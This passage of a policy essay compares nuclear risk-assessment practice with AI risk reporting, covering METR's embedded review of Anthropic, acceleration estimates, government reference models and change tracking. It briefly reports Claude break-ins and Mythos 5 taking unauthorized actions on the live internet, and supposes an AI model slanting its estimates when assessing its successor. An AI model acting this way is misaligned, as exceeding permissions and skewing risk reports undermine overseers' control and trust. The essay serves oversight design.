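METR was right about the wording. A plant with an estimated core damage frequency of 0.985 in 10,000 per year would technically meet a goal of 1 in 10,000, but no NRC reviewer would find that margin very reassuring. The uncertainty in Anthropic's estimate is also far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. A reviewer who saw only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to 2.

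### Measuring the acceleration

METR also published an investigation of its own that day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In it, METR examined whether Anthropic's AI models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI.

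The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. It then considered this comparison along with its other evidence to form an overall judgment.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
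| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index calculated with all developers' AI models | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it is, or its AI models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Even if the earlier scores were accurate, 2 is near the middle of the interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so based on the index alone, the odds that the pace has doubled are close to even.

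The estimate covers "well-specified" tasks, which a computer can grade. METR cautioned that progress on messier work may have accelerated less (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Members of METR's team disagreed about parts of the evidence but were confident that growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration.

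METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If AI caused 80 percent of the extra speed, a doubled pace means that AI alone has multiplied progress by about 1.8. The pace would then meet a threshold of two if every cause of acceleration counted, but not if only AI's contribution did. A standard for such estimates would have to specify which causes count.

METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding back Anthropic's progress. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own successors, less than a year away. But the starting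 pace could be 1.3 or 3 times the old one, so extrapolation supports a wide range of dates.

Anthropic could redact any private information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, since evidence about what speeds up research at one company could help its rivals. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, to state that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but it could not describe some of the redacted evidence clearly without revealing it.

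Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. Because WASH-1400's event trees were public, analysts could keep using them after the NRC disowned the report's overall estimate. If METR's estimate turns out to be wrong, outsiders will have much less of the reasoning to reuse or correct.

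### Evaluators with desks at the company

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had begun receiving this access. The company had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

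Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. In the acceleration assessment, METR published its main conclusions but not most of the best evidence for them, which shows how much this exception can cover.

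Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit specializing in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It is in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. Its criteria for evaluators include knowing how tests of AI models can go wrong and being independent, which means having no stake in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access.

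Companies that give evaluators access to their systems also take a security risk. In August METR disclosed two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work on Anthropic's equipment may reduce this risk, but it makes them more dependent on the company.

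### Is METR independent enough?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR is nothing like those supervisors. The essay came out in September, before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, but most of its objections still apply.

METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic employs thousands. Gyges thinks only a few of METR's employees work directly on evaluating AI models. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which they sell access to their models, and Gyges values these at millions of dollars. METR also has indirect financial links to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, funded the organization from which METR split off. Coefficient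 Giving's former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. METR has since received $10 million from a RAND program that Coefficient Giving funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

Gyges considers the social ties the most serious problem. The main evidence comes from METR, which has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors. Finally, METR has no legal powers, and Anthropic can simply end the arrangement.

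Whether METR is too small depends on the job. Its acceleration assessment took about 28 person-weeks, close to the 30 person-weeks of a nuclear peer review, in which six reviewers work for five weeks. Six full-time evaluators could carry out about ten assessments of that size a year. That is enough to review every major risk report that Anthropic publishes, but not to supervise the daily work of thousands of people, as the comparison with banks would require. METR can also afford to grow, as it reports raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

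The nuclear rules are no stricter than METR's practice on social and financial ties, since they bar only people who worked on the risk model itself from reviewing it. Nuclear reviewers can have such ties to the industry because they grade against a written standard and the NRC can question the result. METR's ties matter more because nobody with comparable authority checks its work.

METR has also published conclusions that a captive reviewer would probably have softened. In May it rejected the support for one of Anthropic's main claims. In November, as Anthropic prepared for its initial public offering, METR wrote that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Chan and Huamani. Outsiders can't see the criticisms METR withheld, and its account of the four-company study shows that there were some. METR's policy of disclosing important redactions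 helps only if METR, rather than the company, decides which ones are important, and it doesn't address the objection that Anthropic can end METR's access.

### What a nuclear reviewer would miss

METR has no written standard comparable to the nuclear one. In the four-company study it organized its evidence by means, motive and opportunity, while in its reviews of risk reports it mostly followed Anthropic's own argument. METR has called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public, and has since proposed three assessments that could become part of a standard. The first would examine a developer's internal incidents and whether training may hide signs of worse misalignment. The second would examine whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and the third how much faster AI is making development. The proposals specify what to investigate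 but not yet how good the evidence must be. Cotra's argument that evidence has to come before verification may explain why.

With no set requirements to grade, METR gives a verdict on a whole section, such as agreeing that the risk is low or finding that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. A developer can usually work out from the review what to improve, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether the next report is better. If the May review had used the draft requirements for an AI standard and graded scope at Capability Category I but uncertainty and documentation "not met", a reviewer of the August report could have started with those two unmet requirements.

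METR's practice of reviewing a draft and then its revision is a basic form of tracked closure. It shows that criticism can lead a developer to change a document before publishing the final version. But the criticisms aren't numbered, and nobody certifies that the developer has dealt with each one. Anthropic also reorganized its argument about misalignment and revised its threshold for automated research between the February and August reports. A numbered finding would have stayed open through those changes until Anthropic resolved it or explained why it no longer applied.

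No regulator bases decisions on METR's reviews, although METR gives technical help to the European AI Office and works with the UK's AI Security Institute, whereas a nuclear plant owner has to address unresolved findings when it applies to the NRC. When METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold, it was up to Anthropic, which had written the threshold, to decide what to do next.

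## A government reference model to check developers' estimates

METR's reviews start from Anthropic's argument, just as a nuclear peer review starts from the plant owner's risk model. NRC analysts can also make their own estimate of a plant's risk using the agency's Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models. A government body could keep a similar reference model for AI, but it would be useful only if some of its inputs came from sources other than the developers.

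### What the NRC's models contain

SPAR models grew out of two sets of simplified event trees from the early 1980s. In October 2015, 75 models covered all 99 commercial reactors then operating, according to NRC's *Status of the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*. Idaho National Laboratory, a government research center, builds them for the agency.

Each SPAR model uses event trees and fault trees to represent a particular plant, as the owner's model does. But all 75 use the same naming rules, logic and methods for estimating failures and human errors, so an analyst who knows one can quickly use another. The default inputs come from industry-wide records, and analysts can replace them with plant-specific figures.

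The SPAR models' fault trees are generally less detailed than the plant owners', although some treat shared causes of failure and losses of outside power in a more sophisticated way. All 75 models cover accidents that begin inside a plant running at power, but in 2015 only 22 also covered fires and external hazards such as earthquakes.

In 2010 NRC staff and industry experts peer reviewed two representative models against the industry's standard. The staff finished the most important improvements five years later. The staff also compare their results with the plant owner's when the owner volunteers them, checking the total core damage frequency, the chance of core damage after each type of initiating event, the combinations of failures that contribute most, and the importance of each component. *SPAR Model Structural Efficiencies* (Schroeder, Henry and Ma, 2013) describes joint work by the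 NRC and the power industry's research institute on the technical issues that most affect SPAR results.

Other regulators have managed without such models. Spain's, for example, has relied on the operators' own models, which it inspects.

The NRC uses SPAR models mainly to judge how serious a defect or an event was. In 2024, owners filed 165 event reports, and the agency selected 24 events for analysis (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). In one event that year, a relief valve at the South Texas Project failed to open. Hunter (2025, *Final ASP Analysis*) estimated that the condition had added 3 in a million to the chance of core damage.

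### A cracked fuel pipe in South Carolina

The NRC grades defects by color. White means low to moderate significance and normally corresponds to an increase in core damage frequency between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per year. Yellow means substantial significance and covers increases between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year.

On November 2, 2022, staff at the Virgil C. Summer plant were running a 24-hour test of a backup diesel generator when a fuel pipe began to leak. They stopped the test after about six hours and found a crack more than a third of the way around the pipe. Fuel fittings on the plant's generators had also cracked in 2003, 2014 and 2020. The owner, Dominion Energy, had replaced the parts each time without correcting the underlying weakness.

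Using its SPAR model, the NRC estimated that the defect had raised the core damage frequency by 2.92 in 100,000 per year. It issued a preliminary yellow finding in October 2023 in *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station* (2023). The analyst also listed the important inputs that differed between the two risk models.

| Failure | NRC's probability | Dominion's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Crew cannot control the steam-driven cooling pump after the batteries run out | 0.30 | 0.016 |
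| Crew cannot connect backup power from a nearby hydroelectric switchyard | 0.044 | 0.074 |
| The cooling pump fails during fires in one area | Certain | 0.059 |
| The same backup power is unavailable after a switchyard fire | 0.044 | Certain |

The first pair of numbers differs by a factor of 19. But when the analyst put Dominion's values into the SPAR model, the result rose only to 3.60 in 100,000, because some of Dominion's values were more pessimistic than the NRC's. The results of three other variations the analyst tried also stayed in the yellow range, so the NRC didn't have to decide whose inputs were better.

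Dominion's early estimate was also in the lower part of the yellow range, so the two risk models initially agreed. Dominion then changed its usual model, which left out the portable generators and pumps that American plants acquired after the Fukushima accident. *Regulatory Conference Supporting Documentation* (Carr, 2023), sent to the NRC on October 31, included a consultants' study that took this equipment into account. In the study, the damaged generator runs for six hours before it fails. The crew then has about five and a half hours to get cooling water flowing with portable equipment, even if the steam-driven pump fails immediately. The NRC's model already included portable equipment, but it made little difference because the pump failed early in the most important sequences, leaving too little time to use it.

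The NRC issued a final white finding on December 21, according to its *2023 Reactor Actions*. Newsday (2023) reported that the agency lowered the grade after Dominion showed that the generator could still run for six hours in an emergency. If the NRC followed its usual numerical ranges, its estimate must have fallen by at least about two thirds.

The published SPAR analysis helped resolve the case because Dominion could see which assumption to challenge. However, the consultants were also told to find further refinements that would reduce the estimate, and their changes applied only to this case, not to the model Dominion normally uses. An owner facing a yellow finding will look much harder for errors that overstate the risk than for errors that understate it. With its own model, the NRC can at least test the corrections an owner proposes.

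Owners can now skip part of this exchange. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the NRC began letting its staff offer a "choice call" in June 2026, in which an owner chooses between receiving a preliminary finding it can answer and receiving the final finding immediately.

### One model for each type of risk

The NRC needs a separate model for each plant because plants have different equipment and an accident usually starts at a single plant. But the harm from AI misuse depends in large part on criminals, victims and police, who are the same whichever company's AI model the criminals use.

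A government should therefore build one reference model for each type of risk, with a separate set of inputs for each developer. For five developers and four types of risk, it would maintain four models instead of 20. Unlike separate models for each developer, a single ransomware model could also count each criminal once and follow those who switch from one developer's AI model to another's.

| Part of the reference model | Main source | Same for every developer? |
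|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers and attempts | Police and intelligence agencies | Yes |
| Victims' defenses and losses | Insurers and incident reports | Yes |
| Help that the AI model gives attackers | The government's own tests | No |
| Effect of safeguards | Attempts by government testers to get past them, and developers' raw logs | No |
| Switching between AI models | Investigations of past attacks | Yes |

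Risks from AI agents inside a company are more like those at a power plant, because each developer has its own monitoring and access controls. The government could use a standard template for these risks, as the NRC does, and fill it in separately for each developer.

Cybercrime is the best place to start. Jackson and colleagues suggest that groups could build risk models from shared parts, such as common attack steps, and consider the MITRE ATT&CK catalog a good starting point. They know of no equivalent for biological weapons or loss of control. The first version should also be simple, because participants in their workshop doubted that current data justify more complex models, and SPAR models are useful even though they are less detailed than plant owners' models.

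### Who could hold it

Three public bodies could plausibly hold the reference model: the UK AI Security Institute, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the European Commission's AI Office.

| Body | Useful data and access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Its own tests of AI models for national security risks, and contact with US security agencies | Depends largely on developers' cooperation |
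| UK AI Security Institute | Simulated networks for cyberattack tests, and access to some AI models before release | Also depends largely on cooperation |
| EU AI Office | Developers' reports under the Code of Practice, and legal power to request documents and access | Most intelligence on attackers belongs to national governments |

All three employ or hire technical specialists, but none is known to have a permanent team for risk models like the one in Idaho. No government appears to have a quantitative AI risk model in regular use. The closest thing is the work of SaferAI, a nonprofit that says it has begun partnering with AI safety institutes and the European Commission to help organizations develop their own risk modeling. SaferAI also says it will publish all nine of its cyber risk models and is extending its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

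For cybercrime, a joint British and American model seems the most promising. The UK institute could supply test results, CAISI could obtain threat data, and a national laboratory could maintain the model for both. The EU AI Office could use the published version and add what it learns from developers' reports. The laboratory should not also help developers with their risk models, because participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues warned against letting one organization support and audit the same model.

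### A dispute over one number

In the running example, the developer estimates that ransomware attacks on small firms cause $123 million of damage a year with AI. Suppose the government's reference model gives $300 million.

| Input | Developer | Reference model | Source of the government's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 300 | 300 | Police records |
| Attempts per actor per year | 20 | 20 | The industry report that the developer also used |
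| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.041 | 0.10 | Government tests and insurers' records |
| Loss per success | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | Insurers' records |
| Expected loss per year | $123 million | $300 million | |

The two estimates differ only because they use different chances of success. The government can confirm this by putting the developer's 0.041 into the reference model, which then also gives $123 million.

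They can then compare the four steps. The developer uses 0.45 for each. The government also uses 0.45 for breaking into the network, but uses 0.55 for gaining an administrator's powers, 0.62 for disabling the backups and 0.65 for locking the files. Its figures for the later steps are higher because a firm that has already let attackers in probably has poor defenses. The product of the government's four figures is 0.10.

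Evidence could settle this. Suppose insurers have records of 400 recent break-ins by criminals who used AI. The attackers should have gained an administrator's powers in about 180 of them, give or take 20, if the developer is right about the second step, and in about 220 if the government is right. Forty records would be too few, because the expected numbers would be 18 and 22, and chance could easily account for that difference.

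As at Summer, some decisions could be made without settling the dispute. One estimate is above the earlier limit of $200 million a year and the other is below it, but both are far below $2 billion.

### Evidence the developer cannot see

Governments could contribute most to estimates of how many attackers there are, what they plan and what methods they use, because police and intelligence agencies collect information that companies cannot. But much of this information is secret. Dominion could answer the NRC point by point because the agency had published its probabilities, which a developer could not do if the decisive input were classified.

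The government could run the reference model twice, once with public inputs and once with secret ones. Suppose the public estimate is 300 ransomware criminals and the secret estimate is 450. The model's result would rise from $300 million to $450 million. The government could tell the developer that secret evidence about the number of attackers raises the total by half, without revealing its sources. The developer's employees with security clearances could examine the evidence itself.

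Jackson and colleagues report support for tiered disclosure of this kind, in which the public sees the general results and trusted technical bodies see the detailed scenarios and inputs. Participants thought that a risk model's structure would often be more useful to share than its numbers, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. That seems right for ransomware, since criminals already know the steps. For biological weapons, an attacker could learn from the structure alone which steps are hardest and how to get around them, so the government might publish only a summary.

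Developers also have information that the government needs, such as records of blocked attacks, but may fear lawsuits or bad publicity if they share it. Workshop participants suggested legal protection for those who report risks in good faith. They also cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports that airlines were reluctant to give directly to their regulator. A similar intermediary could supply the reference model with data from several developers without naming them.

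### Keeping several models

A government's risk model can also be wrong, and a single official model could discourage people from looking for its mistakes. Jackson and colleagues found growing agreement that the field should expect to use several models. Different questions may need different models. A model used to check whether a risk has crossed a limit has to be most reliable near that limit, while a model used to choose safeguards has to represent how each safeguard works.

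The models should differ in structure as well as in their inputs. One could follow SaferAI's scenarios, which set out sequences of attack steps. Another could be a broader Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on those feeding into it. Jackson and colleagues describe a network that includes defenders' controls, though a standard Bayesian network cannot represent attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other.

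Weather forecasters combine several models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. A government could eventually do this for ransomware, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to use for setting the weights. A simple average could also hide the reason for a disagreement. The average of $123 million and $300 million is about $212 million, a figure that neither model supports. Publishing both estimates and explaining that the models differ on the chance of success would be better.

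Someone would still have to summarize the results for policymakers. Workshop participants considered a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which draws on many independent models. But they noted that the need for consensus exposes the IPCC to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. An AI body would face similar pressure from governments and companies with a stake in the industry. It could limit the effect of that pressure by publishing each model's result alongside its summary, so that policymakers could see any high estimates the summary left out.

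### When the reference model repeats the developer's errors

Using several models offers little protection against errors in the inputs they share. In the ransomware example, the developer and the government both assume 20 attempts per criminal because they took the number from the same report. If the true number is 60, both estimates are too low by a factor of three. The developer's should be $369 million and the government's $900 million, but comparing the two estimates would not reveal the error.

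The problem is worse if the government borrows inputs from the developer. If it could not measure the chance of success and used the developer's 0.041, both models would give $123 million, and a reader might take the agreement as confirmation.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a developer's estimate is far too low. Suppose also that an independent reference model would agree with a sound estimate 90 percent of the time, and with one that is far too low 20 percent of the time. If the two agree, the chance that the developer's estimate is far too low falls to (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9), or about 9 percent. If the reference model is built on the developer's inputs and agrees 90 percent of the time in both cases, the chance stays at 30 percent.

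SPAR models are not fully independent either. NRC staff took the fire sequences for the Vogtle plant from the owner's fire model, and the NRC's status report implies that they did the same for Summer. Fires accounted for 96 percent of the agency's 2023 estimate for Summer. Dominion's consultants later inspected the turbine building and its drawings, and removed dozens of cases in which Dominion's model had a fire damaging equipment or cables it could not reach. If NRC staff had copied such cases into the SPAR model, its early agreement with Dominion's model was weaker evidence than it seemed. The consultants considered these corrections minor compared with the effect of the portable equipment, so the corrections probably did not decide the outcome.

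The NRC's industry-wide failure rates also depend on information from owners, but owners report individual failures at many plants, so one optimistic owner has much less influence on these rates than on its own final estimate. An AI reference model should likewise use developers' raw logs and test transcripts instead of their conclusions, and its holder should run its own tests where it can. If the holder uses an AI model to simulate experts, that model should come from a different developer than the one under review, although the two developers' models may still share errors from similar training data.

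Only the developer can supply some inputs, such as how often its staff switch off its filters. The reference model's documentation should mark these values as the developer's. Analysts could report the total risk twice, once with the developer's value and once with a deliberately pessimistic one. If the two totals would lead to different decisions, the government needs its own measurement of that input before it can say that the reference model supports the developer's estimate.

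## Keeping the risk model in step with new AI models

An input that the developer and the government both measured correctly can be wrong a few months later if the developer has released a more capable AI model or changed a safeguard. Nuclear plants change too, and their owners use configuration control to keep each risk model matched to its plant.

### How plant owners track changes

A nuclear plant's risk model goes out of date when engineers replace a pump, managers rewrite an emergency procedure, or another year of tests yields new failure data. Under the ASME/ANS standard for Level 2 risk models, owners monitor the model's inputs, maintain and upgrade the model, track pending changes, control the computer codes, and document all of this. The part on configuration control, which lists these tasks, largely mirrors the one in the main standard.

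Pending changes are those the analysts know about but have not yet put into the risk model. An owner doesn't have to update the model after each one, but has to consider their combined effect before using the model for a decision. For example, ten changes that each raise the core damage frequency by 5 percent together raise it by about 63 percent.

Owners also distinguish maintenance of the risk model from upgrades. Under the test that NRC staff endorsed in 2020, a change is an upgrade if it introduces a method new to the model, applies an existing method in a different context, or triggers requirements or capability categories that did not apply before. A plant's first fire analysis, for example, is an upgrade. Any other change, such as updating a pump's failure rates, is maintenance. Only an upgrade needs a new peer review, and that review can cover only the parts that changed.

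The four-year deadline in federal rules applies to plants with combined licenses, which cover both construction and operation. According to the NRC's 2020 guide, the owner must maintain the risk model and upgrade it every four years until the plant permanently closes. Each upgrade must cover the initiating events and operating modes in the standards that the NRC had endorsed a year earlier, so the model's scope grows with the standards. The deadline does not apply to most American reactors, which have older licenses.

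### Thirteen doublings in four years

In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June, Opus 5 later in the summer, Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. That is about one major release every eight weeks, not counting smaller AI models or ones it uses only internally.

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software, which is fast enough that even short delays in updating a risk model would matter.

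| Delay | Length | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| From the end of the period that Anthropic's August report covers to its publication | 30 days | 1.2 times |
| SaferAI's elicitation from human experts | 8 weeks | 1.4 times |
| From the end of that period to METR's review of the section on automated research | 113 days | 2 times |
| Between Anthropic's February and August reports | 6 months | 3.2 times |
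| Between upgrades under the NRC's rule | 4 years | 13 doublings, or about 10,000 times |

The trend may not last four years, but a four-year cycle would be far too long even if progress were several times slower.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The time horizons were less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

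The horizon is a more doubtful measure of real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. The trend is still a reason to repeat the tests often, but a developer should update its risk estimate from the test results rather than multiply it by 1.4 every eight weeks.

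In the running example, 6,000 attempts a year, with a 0.45 chance of success at each step, cause $123 million of damage. Suppose tests of a new AI model raise each probability to 0.60. The estimate becomes

6,000 × 0.60⁴ × $0.5 million ≈ $389 million.

The scenario, steps and formula are unchanged. Each probability has risen by a third, but the total has more than tripled and now exceeds the $200 million limit from the earlier examples. A decision that relied on the old estimate would have been unsupported from the day of the release.

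### A register of assumptions

To find out quickly which numbers a new AI model affects, a developer needs a list of them. Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues proposed tracking the assumption behind each input, together with its evidence and the analysts' confidence in it. The register should also name the person who has to check each entry, and give the value at which the decision would change. For the running example it could look like this, with invented entries:

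| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | Who checks it | Total exceeds $200 million if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 criminals | Police records | Medium | Threat analyst | There are more than about 490 |
| 20 attempts each per year | One industry report | Low | Threat analyst | They make more than about 32 |
| 0.45 chance at each step | Tests of the current AI model | Medium | Head of testing | All four exceed about 0.51 |
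| $0.5 million per success | Insurers' records | High | Risk analyst | It exceeds about $0.81 million |

As the last column shows, the chance at each step needs to rise by only an eighth to cross the limit, so the developer should test it with every new AI model. The developer can update the average loss once a year, using the insurers' figures.

Each warning value assumes that the other inputs stay the same. If the number of criminals, their attempts, the four probabilities and the loss each rise by 10 percent, none reaches its warning value, but the total rises to about $240 million. The developer therefore has to recalculate the total with all pending changes included, as plant owners do.

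The register should include safeguards as well as numbers. The gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters for contractors lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web, and the February risk report came out during that period. If someone had been responsible for checking the entry "filters run on all traffic" against the logs every month, Anthropic might have found the gap within weeks.

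### What should trigger a review

Most workshop participants thought analysts should update the risk model when the evidence changes, as well as on a fixed schedule. With only a fixed schedule, analysts update too rarely when things change fast and waste effort when nothing has changed. Four kinds of event should prompt a developer to review its register.

- **A new AI model.** The review should come before internal use, not just before public release. It should also cover specific abilities. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index, about a month of progress. But on a test of how well AI can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. A trigger based on the index alone could have missed that jump.
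- **A change in safeguards.** This includes switching one off for a group of users, however trustworthy they are.
- **An incident.** Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two sets of them. On July 30 the company reported three of Claude's break-ins, and on August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test. Incidents at other developers should count too, as OpenAI's did for Anthropic.
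- **Wider internal use.** If a developer runs ten times as many agents, or lets them change code without a person's approval, the risk can rise even though the AI model is the same.

Scheduled reviews are still useful as a backstop. Criminals may gradually get better at using the same AI model, with no single event to trigger a review. A quarterly check of the whole register would catch this kind of change.

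### When an update needs new reviewers

Under the nuclear test, the change from 0.45 to 0.60 would be maintenance, because only the data changed. The developer could triple its estimate, or cut it to a third, without a new peer review. The rule works for pumps because new test data seldom move a plant's total that far. For AI models, the test has to consider the size of the change as well as the method. An update should count as an upgrade if it does any of the following:

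1. It introduces a new method or a new kind of evidence, such as a simulated network in place of a benchmark that AI models have saturated.
2. It adds or removes a scenario, a type of attacker or an end state.
3. Together with all other changes since the last peer review, it moves the total by more than a factor of two in either direction, or across a limit on which a decision depends.

Counting from the last peer review stops a developer from splitting a large change into several small ones. The factor of two is a judgment, and a regulator could tighten it for biological weapons.

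Without some such test, reviewers could not keep up. If five developers each had four risk models and updated all of them for a new release every eight weeks, there would be 130 updates a year. Fully reviewing each one with six people over five weeks would take 3,900 person-weeks a year, the full-time work of about 80 people. Having two reviewers spend one week on the changed inputs would take 260 person-weeks. Even that may be optimistic, as workshop participants thought both risk modeling and AI model testing lacked the resources to keep up with new risks.

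### Limits while a review is pending

A developer that has found a large change should be able to act on it without waiting for reviewers. Until the review is complete, it should use the most pessimistic value its evidence allows and restrict the AI model enough to stay within the limit.

Suppose the tests of the new AI model are incomplete, and 0.60 is the highest plausible chance at each step. With an unrestricted release, the estimated damage would be $389 million. The developer instead offers the AI model only to vetted customers, and estimates that 50 of the 300 criminals will get access anyway. Those 50 would cause about $65 million of damage, and the 250 who still use the old AI model would cause about $102 million. The total of $167 million is below the limit, so the restricted release can go ahead.

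The restrictions should stay until the reviewers finish, because a developer would gain from delaying the review if the restrictions lapsed automatically. The reviewers also need a deadline, or a slow review would become a ban that nobody had decided on.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a stricter rule. A dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate would halt further development or deployment until it was resolved. That seems right for AI models that could help someone make biological weapons, where one mistake could kill thousands of people. For ransomware, a partial release would usually be enough, and it would show how the model behaves in real use. Neither approach works once a developer has published the model's weights.

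### Coverage dates and four-day notices

Anthropic's policy already combines a schedule with a cutoff date. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. The report published on August 14 has a coverage date of July 15, and the explainer *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that Opus 5 came out after that date. By the time METR published its reviews in October and November, Anthropic had also released Opus 5.5.

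A coverage date, like the freeze date the IAEA recommends, is good practice because it lets readers see how old the evidence is. The delay between that date and publication has also become shorter. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) relied mostly on evidence up to August 20 of that year and appeared about ten weeks later, in late October. Mowshowitz remarks that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year ago but now seems long. Anthropic did take some information from after July 15 into account when it raised its misalignment rating partly because of incidents it had disclosed on July 30.

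The rules for the reports change quickly too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. A register should therefore record which version of the policy each estimate was meant to satisfy.

ARI would add much faster notices. It is modeled on American securities law, under which companies file quarterly reports and announce important events within days. Each large developer would send the government a confidential quarterly report on how far it had automated its AI research. The report would include figures an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI output that people examined. If the automation changed materially between reports, the developer would have to file a notice within four business days of discovering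 the change.

Four days is enough time to report a change but far too little to repeat an expert elicitation, so the notice and the revised estimate should have separate deadlines. ARI's notices cover only the automation of research. A sudden improvement in a model's hacking skills would not require one, although a separate rule would make developers report safety incidents promptly. A regulator could extend the notices to the whole risk model by requiring one for any "material" change, defined using the register as a change that takes an input past its warning value or the total past a limit.

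The blueprint protects developers that correct their own errors in good faith, and it would never penalize a developer solely for a truthful disclosure. A company that expects to be punished for reporting a change has a reason not to look for changes.

### AI models that assess their successors

AI could do much of this updating. SaferAI's simulated experts can answer the same questions as human experts without an eight-week process, and an AI model could search incident reports every day for evidence against entries in the register. But a developer would naturally use its best AI model for this, so each model would help assess its successor. The model may slant its answers, as Jackson and colleagues warned simulated experts might, particularly if it can infer what the estimates are for.

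Even a small slant would matter. If the AI model understated each of the four new probabilities by a tenth, giving 0.54 instead of 0.60, the total would fall from $389 million to $255 million. A reviewer would hardly notice the error in any single answer. Honest mistakes could have the same effect. Jackson and colleagues cite research which found that AI models' estimates are skewed toward situations common in their training data and differ from one AI model to another. An attack that only the newest AI model makes possible is very rare in that data.

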